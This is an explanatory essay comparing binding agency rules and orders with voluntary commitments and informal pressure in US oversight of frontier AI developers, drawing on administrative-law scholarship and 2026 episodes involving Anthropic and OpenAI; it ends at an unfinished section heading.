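# Formal Rules versus Voluntary Commitments in the Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

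## What formal and voluntary oversight are

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Oversight is how outsiders find out what these companies are building, judge whether it is safe and get them to change course. Governments can do this through law, by publishing rules and issuing orders under a statute, which those affected can respond to and challenge in court. They can also use informal governance, steering companies through pledges, requests, guidance, threats or private deals.

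The US government used both formal and voluntary oversight in June 2026. The Commerce Department put a binding export control order on Anthropic, and about two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Both companies held back a product, but only Anthropic was legally required to, and that difference affects what others can find out, check or contest afterwards.

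### The instruments, from weakest to strongest in law

The table lists instruments in order of increasing legal force, starting with those that have none. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law doesn't require a company to make. An agency threat is an official's warning of future action, given without a rule or an order.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can challenge it |
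|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | Staff, investors and critics, by argument |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody directly, though laws against deceiving customers or investors may reach a false promise | The same people, with a public text to point to |
| Request from an official | Nobody | The company, by refusing |
| Guidance | Nobody on the guidance alone; the agency must rely on the law behind it | Affected parties, if it has legal consequences |
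| Agency threat | Nobody, until the agency follows it with a real action | The company, with difficulty before that action comes |
| Binding order | The agency, with the penalties its statute provides | The company, and others with standing |
| Published rule | The agency, against everyone the rule covers | Anyone with standing |
| Licence | The agency, by refusing, suspending or revoking it | The applicant or holder, and others with standing |

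Company policies and pledges are part of what lawyers call soft law. The Federation of American Scientists also classes Microsoft's Responsible AI Principles and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as soft law. The framework is not binding, even though NIST is a US government body. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that NIST's statute lets it set standards but gives it no power to enforce them or penalise anyone who departs from them.

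The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes two kinds of guidance: interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads its statutes and regulations, and policy statements, which explain how it intends to use its discretion. In principle, agencies can't use guidance to bind people, and breaking it is not in itself an offence, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Guidance is still easy to mistake for law because it comes from an agency, and a company that knows how the agency reads the law will often follow it. The report also records critics' complaint that agencies use guidance to bind people without adequate accountability.

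Under a licensing scheme, a company needs the agency's approval before it acts, whereas under an ordinary rule it can act without approval as long as it complies. Mark and Scher take their models from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a firm must satisfy the regulator about an aircraft design, drug or reactor before using or selling it.

A request with no legal force can still be hard to refuse, though. OpenAI was free to refuse the White House, but it had just watched the government act against a rival. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the review scheme that the government set up that summer as voluntary but "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and calls the scheme a de facto licensing system. The White House rejects that description. One of its officials told CNBC that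 cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Both accounts can be accurate, since a sensible company may cooperate even when the law allows it to refuse.

### Rules, orders and courts under the Administrative Procedure Act

In Washington, the meaning of "formal" comes mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the default procedure for federal agencies. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* divides agency decisions into rules and orders. A rule is a statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, including licensing. Roughly, a rule governs an industry from now on, while an order settles what happens to one party.

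An agency normally makes a binding rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority for the rule. Anyone interested may submit data or arguments. The agency considers them, issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and usually waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Members of the public can also petition an agency to issue or repeal a rule.

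The National Archives text includes wide exceptions to the public comment requirement. Guidance needs no comment period, an agency can skip the period for "good cause" if it explains why, and the rulemaking requirements do not apply where a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. The last exception could matter a good deal for AI because the government defended its 2026 interventions on national security grounds.

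For a significant rule, Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 more days of review. That is as much as eight months, not including drafting. An agency therefore can't write a new rule in time to apply to a model that comes out next week, so it has to use an existing rule or something other than a rule.

Agencies can issue orders faster, and the procedure required depends on the statute behind each order. The Act requires a full hearing, with a presiding officer, evidence and cross-examination, only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. The agency must then inform the parties in good time of its legal authority and of the facts and law at issue. Officials who receive private messages about the merits must put them on the public record, and the decision must give findings and reasons on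 every material issue. *Administrative Practice and Procedure*, an edited text of the Act, also requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

What a person can do under formal oversight depends mostly on notice, standing and appeal. Notice means that the agency tells those affected what it proposes and why, early enough for them to respond. A developer can then correct a mistaken test result before the agency decides. Standing is the right to bring a case, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer whose product the government has blocked will usually have standing, but a citizen who simply wants the agency to do its job usually won't. An appeal takes the decision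 to a more senior official in the agency or to a court.

Judicial review is a court's check on an agency's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the court considers whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure, looked at the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The judge does not rerun the safety tests. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave for its decision, so government lawyers cannot defend it with new reasons later. If the court finds against the agency, it can set the decision aside. It can also order an agency to act where it has unlawfully delayed, but it cannot award money damages under the Administrative Procedure Act.

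Two gaps in that protection affect informal governance. First, the Act lets courts review only final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and some courts have refused to hear challenges to press releases and agencies' negotiating positions. Second, the President does not count as an agency. People can still challenge a president's actions on constitutional grounds, but they cannot use the Act to demand the President's reasons.

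### One release, stopped two ways

Suppose a regulator learns that a developer will release a new model in a week. Staff have seen test results suggesting that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities, and they want 30 more days of testing.

Suppose a senior official calls the chief executive of an AI developer, describes a worry about a planned release, asks for a month's delay and mentions that the agency "has other tools". The chief executive agrees the same day. If the worry is well founded, this is an excellent result, because a twenty-minute call has delayed the release.

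The call leaves no record beyond a diary entry and perhaps an email to the developer's staff. The only account of the reasons is what two people remember of the conversation. Because nobody has written down which test result mattered or what would satisfy the agency, the month may stretch to three or shrink to a week. If the developer changes its mind, the agency has nothing to enforce. If the agency was wrong, say because its staff tested an outdated version, the developer can argue but would struggle to find a final agency action to challenge in court. An outside auditor has no written conditions to check, and the water utilities may never hear about any of it.

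In the GPT-5.6 episode, the public learned that the government had asked OpenAI to start with a limited preview partly because the company said so in its launch announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) observed that without clear rules, companies end up navigating personalities and politics as much as policy. As of October, the government had not published the text of its voluntary review framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

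Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued to see the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Allen (2026) announced the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages. It withheld every page, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The statute and the lawsuit got the group only an index describing each withheld record.

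Suppose instead that Congress has passed a law letting the regulator suspend a release for 30 days if it finds a serious risk to critical infrastructure. The law requires written findings, a chance for the developer to respond and quick court review. When Mark and Scher surveyed US law in 2025, it gave regulators no such general power. They concluded that Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because courts now expect clear authority for decisions of great economic or political significance.

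On Monday the staff draft a notice citing the section of the law and attach the test results. The developer receives it on Tuesday and has until noon on Thursday to answer. Its engineers reply that the agency tested an old version. The staff rerun the test on the current version and find that it still gets into the control systems, though less often. On Friday the agency issues its 30-day suspension order, which includes the findings, an answer to the engineers' objection and the conditions for lifting the suspension early. Over the weekend the developer asks a court to postpone the order, and a judge reads the file.

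That file is the record, and it contains the agency's reasons. Both sides now have remedies. The agency can seek penalties if the developer releases the model anyway, and the developer can go ahead with the release if the judge finds the order unlawful. An auditor can test the model against the written conditions. If the agency publishes the order with the dangerous details redacted, researchers and water utilities can read why it acted, although it is harder to say whether any of them could sue.

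The order also took a week of work that the phone call did not. If the release had been due the next morning, the agency would have had to act with almost no notice or act too late, and with little evidence on file it might have lost in court.

An order can also be binding without much procedure. In June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. The directive had the force of law but left almost no time to respond. Formal review requires more than legal force. An agency must make the decision under a statute, by a set procedure and on a record, and someone must be able to challenge it in court.

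### Leverage, and who holds it

Leverage is the ability to make a company or agency disclose, explain, change or stop something when it would prefer not to. It is durable if it outlasts the goodwill, officials and market conditions that produced it. The phone call gave durable leverage only if the delay would still hold after the chief executive resigned in the second week or a rival released an equally strong model.

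The government also comes under pressure through informal channels. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Although the order disclaimed any mandatory authority, "a few last-minute calls" stopped the signing, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The President signed an order on voluntary review in June, but its procedure still depends on industry's willing cooperation, as the law and policy journal Just Security emphasised.

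Three groups want leverage, and an instrument that gives it to one may not give it to the others. Regulators want to change what developers do, often within days. Auditors, the outside bodies that examine a company's claims and controls, need access, a written standard and some consequence when a company fails to meet it. The public includes users, researchers, journalists and people a model might harm. It needs leverage over both the companies and the regulators, who may be too harsh, too lax or too close to the firms they oversee. The phone call gave the regulator a good deal of leverage as long as the chief executive cooperated, but it gave auditors and the public none.

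Scholars of administrative law take three positions on how much oversight should go through formal procedure. Critics of informal governance, such as Lars Noah, argue that pledges and threats give officials wide power that nobody can properly control. Defenders of informal governance, such as Wu (2011) in *Agency Threats*, argue that informal pressure can be the better tool while an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. Critics of heavy procedure argue that hearings, comment periods and lawsuits mostly serve the companies that can afford them, and leave regulators too slow and too cautious to protect anyone else.

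## The case against informal governance

The case against informal governance long predates frontier AI. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that officials make most of their decisions without a hearing or a formal order, and that people are most likely to suffer injustice in these decisions. He defined discretion as any choice that the actual limits on an official's power leave open, including the choice to do nothing. Davis accepted that governments need some discretion, because no rule fits every case, but wanted to eliminate the rest. He thought agencies should publish rules as early as they can. Where no rule settles a case, he wanted them to give their reasons openly, follow their own precedents, and let a second official or a court check the result.

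In 1997 Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, described a use of discretion he called "administrative arm-twisting". An official threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit until a company "voluntarily" does something the agency has no power to order. *The Little Agency That Could* (Noah, 2008) traces the practice at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Why companies agree to requests they could refuse

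Congress originally gave the FDA three ways to enforce the law: seizing products, seeking injunctions and bringing criminal charges. All three are cumbersome, and a warning letter is quicker. In the letter, the agency alleges a violation, sets a deadline and threatens formal proceedings. In letters about drugs and medical devices, it also used to say that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with the company in the meantime. Few manufacturers could afford that, since the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs.

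Recalls worked in much the same way. When Noah wrote, the FDA generally could not order a recall, but companies recalled products at its request because they feared that it would seize the products or, often worse for them, issue a press release. The agency mostly resisted proposals to give it an explicit recall power because, according to one food and drug lawyer whom Noah quotes, officials expected Congress to attach slow procedures to it.

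Even large companies give way when an agency controls the timing of a valuable approval. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million developing olestra, a calorie-free fat substitute, and the FDA approved it in 1996, days before the company's patents expired. The agency warned that it would treat the approval as void if the company did not carry out further studies, although the statute has its own procedure for withdrawing an approval. Procter & Gamble had listed those studies in a letter dated a month after the public comment period closed and less than a week before the approval. Noah suspects last-minute negotiations, which nobody else could have joined.

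It is harder to establish how often companies yield out of fear. Noah cites a 1993 magazine report in which 84% of survey respondents had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA because they feared retaliation. At congressional hearings in 1995, one member thought the threat of retaliation was part of the agency's culture, while another looked more closely at five alleged cases and found the accusations premature. Noah replies that the truth of the accusations hardly matters, since a company that expects retaliation will comply anyway.

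Courts offered companies little help. A company that corrected the alleged violation lost its chance to contest it. If it sued instead, the FDA argued, usually successfully, that the dispute was not ready for a judge because a warning letter is not final agency action. Noah found only one case in which a court stepped in because of a purchasing freeze.

The same gap exists outside drug regulation. *Life in the Law's Shadow* (Blevins, 2017) describes a California nursery owner who plowed 450 acres and then received a demand to stop from the Army Corps of Engineers, which believed the field contained a wetland. The owner could spend two years and $270,000 seeking a permit, abandon a planned orchard, or carry on and risk fines of $37,500 a day if the Corps later sued and won. The owner could not get a hearing. Blevins worked for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limited government,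 and tells the story from the owner's side. But the lack of a hearing would be just as serious if the Corps had been right about the wetland, because the owner would still have had no way to find out.

In a later article, *Governance by the Backdoor*, Noah argues that even when an agency asks only for things it could have ordered, the company and the public lose the safeguards that Congress, the White House and the courts have attached to an order or a rule.

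### Rules that nobody could read in advance

*"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) is the most direct reply to Wu's defence of agency threats. Jerry Brito, then a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, rejects Wu's claim that, without threats, an agency facing a fast-changing industry must choose between a premature rule and doing nothing. He says the agency could also open an inquiry, hold workshops, start a rulemaking and drop it later, or use the emergency provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Brito adds that officials who know too little about an industry to write a good rule also know too little to issue a good threat. Threats may reduce the harm from each mistake, but the public gains nothing if officials then make more mistakes.

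Brito takes his standard from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that governments should act by rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan around it. One of Wu's own examples falls well short of that standard. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month the company had signed a settlement and paid $15,000, without admitting any wrongdoing. The commission later tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a far larger provider, which challenged it in court. In 2010 the court held that the commission had no authority over Comcast's internet service under the statute it relied on,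 so Madison River had probably settled under principles that the commission had no power to enforce.

Brito's longest example is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Some children had swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote to the companies selling such toys, demanding that they stop sales and recall what they had sold. Eleven agreed, but Maxfield & Oberton, which made Buckyballs, refused to comply immediately. The commission's staff then contacted its retailers and suggested they remove the product, which Amazon and several others did. On the afternoon of the deadline, the company submitted a plan for correcting the problem, and the commission filed a formal complaint the next morning. By December the company had closed, before anyone had ruled on whether the magnets were unlawfully dangerous.

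Brito admits that this is one anecdote, and it isn't a clear-cut one. The injuries were real, though the 22 cases in the complaint came to about one for every 100,000 sets sold, and the commission also began formal proceedings. But the calls to retailers had already harmed the company, and the retailers had little reason to fight for somebody else's product. Wu treats a company's freedom to refuse as a check on the agency, but Maxfield & Oberton refused and still went out of business.

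Informal pressure also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. If an agency settles with one company by letter and with its rival by telephone, neither company can compare terms. Formal enforcement does not guarantee equal treatment, though. Noah cites a federal appeals court that in 2000 let the FDA pursue one seller of unapproved drugs while it left sellers of very similar ones alone. Other judges have rebuked the agency for treating similar products inconsistently, but they could do so only because the earlier decisions were available to compare.

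### The FDA's unfinished software policy

Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, worries that informal governance leaves an industry with too little oversight. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), he argues that a flexible early stance tends to become a weak default, which regulators leave in place until a tragedy or another large failure revives interest.

The main example is medical software. In 1989 the FDA drafted a policy on which computer products count as medical devices and how it would regulate them. It never finalized the draft, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that the agency relied on it until 2005, as personal computers spread and the web arrived. The agency then withdrew the draft and, according to Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, erased it from its website, leaving companies unsure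 when it would treat their software as a device.

The FDA explained in 2011 that medical software had grown too quickly and become too varied for a single policy to be practical. It had formally classified some kinds of software as devices, so binding law covered part of the field. For mobile apps, it again used guidance, issuing a draft in 2011 and a final version in 2013. Cortez (2013), in *The Mobile Health Revolution?*, called this a repeat of the old mistake and warned that weak oversight would flood users with ineffective or unsafe products. A 2022 revision of the guidance, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, is still marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its title page.

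Wu's side could use the FDA's explanation to argue that if software changed too fast for a draft to keep up, a binding rule from 1989 might have aged just as badly and been harder to remove. Cortez answers that agencies can experiment with the timing of rules and ways of enforcing them. A rule that expired after three years, for example, would have made the FDA return to the subject in 1992. Cortez would also allow threats as a short first step towards binding action, and reads the FCC's handling of the internet that way, since the agency later turned its threats into regulations. By Brito's dates, that took about six years, from Powell's speech in 2004 to a binding rule in 2010. Cortez considers this a proper use of threats, but Brito criticizes the FCC for bullying a small company without authority.

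### Testing the argument on frontier AI

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier judged the government's June 2026 export letter to Anthropic by four rule-of-law principles:

- **Publicity:** people can find out which rules govern their conduct. The public learned of the restrictions from Anthropic instead of from the government.
- **Prospectivity:** people know the rules in time to adjust. A few scholars had suggested that officials might use export controls this way, but Frazier saw no sign that AI companies had planned for it.
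- **Legality:** officials act only where they have clear authority. Frazier doubted that export controls reach AI models, since their drafters had in mind particular transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model generates new output for anyone who asks.
- **Generality:** officials treat like cases alike. Other developers offered models with advanced cyber capabilities, so if the danger justified one letter, it should have justified several.

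Unnamed officials suggested that a way around the model's safeguards had triggered the restrictions. But according to Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025.

The export letter was binding, but it failed the tests because the government issued it without a formal review. A plain request does no better on publicity or prospectivity, but it passes the legality test almost automatically, because an official needs no statute to ask for a favour. Frazier's list therefore misses part of what is wrong with a request. *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists five criteria, which are authorization, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. Justification and procedural fairness have no clear match among Frazier's four, and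 they apply to requests as much as to orders. The government did badly on justification in both of its June interventions. Bailey wrote in mid-July that it had still given no official notice of why it restricted the models from Anthropic and OpenAI or why it then relented.

Frazier and Rozenshtein use the argument against opponents of government review. They argue that without the voluntary process in the order the White House abandoned in May, the government still gets access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Without a settled process, they also expect a panicked response once somebody uses a model in a serious cyberattack.

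They concede that the written process also had faults. It could have delayed releases by up to 90 days. Officials would have used a classified benchmark to decide which models it covered, and publishing a procedure helps less if its test stays secret. Officials would also have helped choose the "trusted partners" that got early access. This discretion would have let the government favour some companies over others, which is the generality problem again.

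### What changes when there are only a few developers

Noah, Brito and Blevins mostly wrote about agencies that deal with many companies, some of them tiny. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their chief executives can get a meeting at the White House. These differences weaken some parts of the critics' argument and strengthen others.

Unwritten rules are less of a problem for a large developer, whose executives can ask officials what they want. A smaller developer or an outside auditor can't, and the answer may change from one call to the next. Private deals also exclude outsiders more completely in a small industry. A regulator has to publish its expectations to reach thousands of food producers, but it can call most frontier developers in an afternoon.

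Unequal treatment does more damage in a market with few companies. If the government stops one of five leading developers, the other four can take its customers. Unequal treatment is also harder to prove in such a market, because there are few earlier cases to compare and each developer can say that its model is different.

A frontier developer can pay for the kind of lawsuit that Comcast won and Madison River avoided, so the lack of court review matters less in that respect. But court cases take time, and models quickly become outdated. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that pace, a company that wins its case after a year may already have replaced the model it wanted to release.

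AI differs most from Noah's examples in how much companies depend on the agency. A drug company needs the FDA's approval for each new product and often sells to the government as well, whereas an AI developer needs no such approval and so has less to lose by refusing. The government also depends on developers. The Commerce Department's testing centre can examine unreleased models because companies have signed agreements allowing it, and Bailey doubts that the government has enough technical expertise to judge the risks without their help.

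Procter & Gamble was also rich and well advised, but it gave way when its patents were about to expire. A developer racing to release its next model faces similar pressure, especially if officials can threaten export controls. Bargaining power in AI seems to depend on timing. The White House dropped its executive order after a few calls in May 2026, and OpenAI gave way to the White House in June.

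### Two complaints that need different remedies

Critics of informal governance often mix two complaints. The first is that officials can coerce companies into concessions that the law would not let them demand. The second is that companies can escape duties that a law would have imposed, by making promises that nobody enforces or by talking officials out of acting. Noah, Brito and Blevins mainly make the first complaint, and Cortez mainly makes the second. Frazier and Rozenshtein make both. They argue that the back channels leave developers exposed to arbitrary demands, and they also call voluntary cooperation the "ceiling" of the administration's AI policy, meaning that the government would ask for nothing more.

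When oversight is informal, coercion and leniency can look identical from outside. If an official's phone call delays a release by a month, the official may have coerced the company on weak evidence of danger, or the company may have escaped a six-month delay that the evidence justified. Without a record, nobody else can tell which happened.

The FDA often made drug companies promise further studies as a condition of approval, at a time when the statute didn't mention such studies. Noah says the agency then did a poor job of holding companies to those promises. According to a newspaper report that Noah cites, 65% of the promised studies were still pending in 2006, though some may not yet have been due. Congress broadened the agency's authority over such studies in 2007.

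The table matches remedies to complaints. The first remedy comes from Blevins, who argues that the constitutional right to due process should apply as soon as an agency makes a threat. The time limit follows from Cortez's advice to use threats only briefly.

| Remedy | Coercion | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing for the company when an agency threatens it | The company can correct errors before it gives in | No help, and officials may become less willing to raise concerns |
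| Earlier court review for the company | A judge can test whether the agency has the authority it implies | No help, and the company may sue to gain time |
| A legal duty with penalties | Officials gain power, but within written limits | The company can no longer refuse or quietly drop a promise |
| A time limit on informal measures | Open-ended pressure has to stop | The agency must make a binding rule or let the matter go |
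| Publication of requests, replies and reasons | Others can see demands that have no legal basis | Others can see weak deals and broken promises |
| A right for outsiders to obtain records or sue | Some help, if the records reveal improper pressure | Someone besides the agency can object |

A remedy for one complaint can make the other worse. If every warning letter entitled its recipient to a hearing, the FDA would presumably send fewer of them, including the ones patients needed. Stronger legal powers carry the opposite risk, because they let an agency threaten heavier penalties. The nursery owner had reason to fear the Corps because Congress had authorized penalties of $37,500 a day.

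A statute can both protect developers from coercion and stop them from escaping oversight, which is roughly what several people in the AI debate have asked for. According to the Cato Institute commentary, Anthropic said after the export letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. Bailey wants the law to settle who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse. Most of these provisions would protect developers from coercion. Whether they would also stop developers from escaping oversight depends on who gets the recourse. If only developers can appeal, courts will hear challenges to orders that seem too harsh, but not to an agency's decision not to issue an order.

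## The case for voluntary commitments and informal pressure

Legislators drafting a statute like the one Bailey wants must decide in advance which models it covers and what evidence justifies a delay. They may not yet know enough to decide either well. Tim Wu, a Columbia Law School professor who advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011 and 2012, based his defence of informal pressure on this problem. He argues that in some industries an agency should prefer a threat to a rule, though he acknowledges that most legal writers see threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process.

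### How uncertainty favours a threat

Wu counts a warning letter, a speech or a private meeting as a threat if officials use it to warn that they may act over something a company is doing or planning. General guidelines and reports don't count.

The argument starts with an agency that notices a new practice in a fast-moving industry and can't tell how harmful it is or whether it will still exist in two years. As Brito summarises the essay, the agency has three options. It can make law, but this writes a guess into a rule that may last for many years, and lawsuits over the rule create more uncertainty. It can wait, but companies may then settle their habits and business models before anyone has represented the public's interests. Or it can issue a threat, which influences companies while they are still making these choices. The agency can withdraw the threat if its guess is wrong, and write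 a rule once the facts are clear. Wu adds that companies may prefer threats to the paralysis of formal proceedings.

Some invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Say that a wrong standard does 10 units of harm a year, the same as having no standard, and that a correct one prevents all of it if everyone complies. The agency needs three years to replace a bad rule but only six months to correct a bad threat. Some companies ignore threats, though, so even a correct threat leaves 2.5 units of harm a year. Over three years, the expected harm is:

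| Chance that the agency's first guess is wrong | Rule | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 9 |
| 20% | 6 | 8.25 |

With these numbers, the threat does better than the rule until the agency knows enough to bring its chance of error below about 29%. Different numbers would move that point, but the rule would still do better once the agency knows more, which is why Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in mature, settled industries.

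Wu also lists uses of threats that he presumes to be abusive, including threats meant to get around explicit limits Congress has placed on an agency's power. He assumes that a company can refuse and make the agency prove its case, and he admits that the approach relies on faith that agencies will represent the public's interest reasonably well.

### Bamboo shirts and internet calls

One of Wu's examples is a set of letters the FTC sent to retailers about clothing. In August 2009 the agency took action against four manufacturers that it accused of selling rayon as bamboo. In January 2010 its staff wrote to 78 retailers, warning that clothes labelled as bamboo might be rayon and threatening action if they were. Brito, who reconstructed these dates, objects that the letter did not show that the staff had evidence against the retailers who received it. Wu sees this as an advantage, because a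 letter can stop a practice before the agency knows all the facts. Testing the stock of 78 retailers and suing the offenders would have taken far longer.

The letters also had a legal effect later. In January 2013 the FTC announced that four of the retailers, Amazon, Macy's, Sears and Leon Max, would pay a total of $1.26 million for allegedly continuing to mislabel rayon after the warning. Blevins, a critic of threats, notes that a warning can turn a careless violation into a wilful one. Ignoring a letter is therefore riskier, even though the letter itself is not binding.

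The example shows that letters are cheap and can work, but it is weaker evidence for Wu's point about uncertainty, because the law on fibre labels was old, a laboratory can identify rayon, and the agency lacked information only about particular shops.

Wu's other main example, the FCC's action against Madison River for blocking internet calls, involved much more uncertainty, since nobody had settled what internet providers owed their customers. Wu later described the case, in *Why the Courts Will Have to Save Net Neutrality*, as the moment when net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block lawful services, went from an academic proposal to part of American law. Brito thinks that, given the later court ruling in the Comcast case, the FCC's action breaks Wu's own rule against evading limits set by Congress, although a missing power isn't quite the same as an explicit limit.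 Neither example fully meets Wu's conditions, because the FTC had clear authority over bamboo labels but faced little uncertainty about the law, and the FCC's authority over Madison River was doubtful.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a different defence of informality in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the wide base by trying to persuade a company to fix a problem. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

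Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources and because many companies will do the right thing if somebody explains the problem. Starting with punishment would waste their goodwill. But some companies will cooperate only if refusing would be worse for them, so the regulator needs severe sanctions as a last resort, though it rarely has to use them. It also needs intermediate sanctions, because if its only option is to close a company down, the company may reasonably guess that the regulator won't do it.

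*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) reviews research on regulatory threats across many industries. Studies of the US environmental and securities regulators found that official pressure made companies more likely to adopt voluntary schemes. Other environmental research found that companies were more likely to make voluntary agreements that went beyond the law when regulators were committed to enforcing it. These findings support Ayres and Braithwaite, but they mostly show that companies joined the schemes, which a company can do without reducing much harm. As Álvarez Ugarte points out, private and informal threats are also the hardest to study. The research will miss any that stay secret, including both successful and abusive ones.

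In June 2026 the US government had few options between a request like the one it made to OpenAI and an export control order like the one it gave Anthropic. A developer that receives a request in this situation has to guess whether officials would take such a drastic step next.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator, partly to stop officials from growing too close to the industry. Álvarez Ugarte proposes a narrower safeguard, more openness about routine communications between officials and companies. Either proposal would keep the speed of informal contact, such as a phone call, while giving outsiders some way to find out about it.

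### Private standards and private certifiers

Some defenders of voluntary governance would leave much of the work of governing AI to bodies outside government. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for standards, which are agreed ways of designing a product, testing it or running an organisation. An AI standard might specify how to test a model for hacking ability, or who at the company must approve a release. Companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups typically write such standards by consensus, and companies then choose whether to adopt them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, which wrote many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership and does most of its work on open mailing lists.

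Mueller and Yoo don't claim that this is ideal. They call it a "second-best" approach and compare it with regulation as it works in practice, because no real institution can be fast, expert, democratic and cheap all at once. They see four advantages over regulation:

- Competing standards let companies try several approaches and keep the ones that work.
- The people closest to the technology help write the standards.
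- Standards bodies can respond faster when the technology changes.
- The same standard can apply in many countries.

Some supporters of voluntary standards concede that nobody has to follow them, that industry may capture the process of setting them, and that the public may have little say in that process. They think better-designed standards bodies and government support can keep these problems manageable.

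The comparison with the internet is imperfect because many internet standards largely enforce themselves. A browser that ignores the protocol can't load the page, but a developer that skips a safety test still has a working product and can release it sooner. Safety standards therefore need some outside pressure, perhaps from customers, insurers or courts. Even without that pressure, standards can make developers' promises more precise. Mueller and Yoo note that principles such as fairness and accountability give little guidance on how to build an AI system. If a standard specifies a particular test, an auditor can check whether a company ran it, which isn't possible with a promise to be "responsible".

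A reward for joining could supply some of the missing pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), by the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, proposes one. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims, or lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse its models. It would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection law.

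Ball prefers several private oversight bodies to a central regulator, partly because fixed rules about models go out of date quickly. Many legal thresholds, for example, were designed before developers relied on heavy further training to produce "reasoning" models, and would have missed those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would therefore have the private bodies oversee the whole company, including its internal research and security practices. Having several bodies would also let different methods of checking compete.

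Competition could also make the certifying bodies lenient, since developers would choose among them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. A harder problem is that someone hurt by a criminal's use of a certified model would lose a possible claim against the developer and would have to rely on the certifier having done its job. Protection from such claims also gives developers little reason to join if courts rarely hold them responsible for what customers do.

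Although joining would be voluntary, the scheme would need a statute. It would provide a written standard for auditors and a consequence for developers that fail to meet it, which most voluntary commitments lack. For now, any legal consequence has to come from existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that long-standing general law, such as contract, tort and criminal law, is as ready for new technology as it was for old. For public promises, the most useful general law is probably the Federal Trade Commission Act.

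### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

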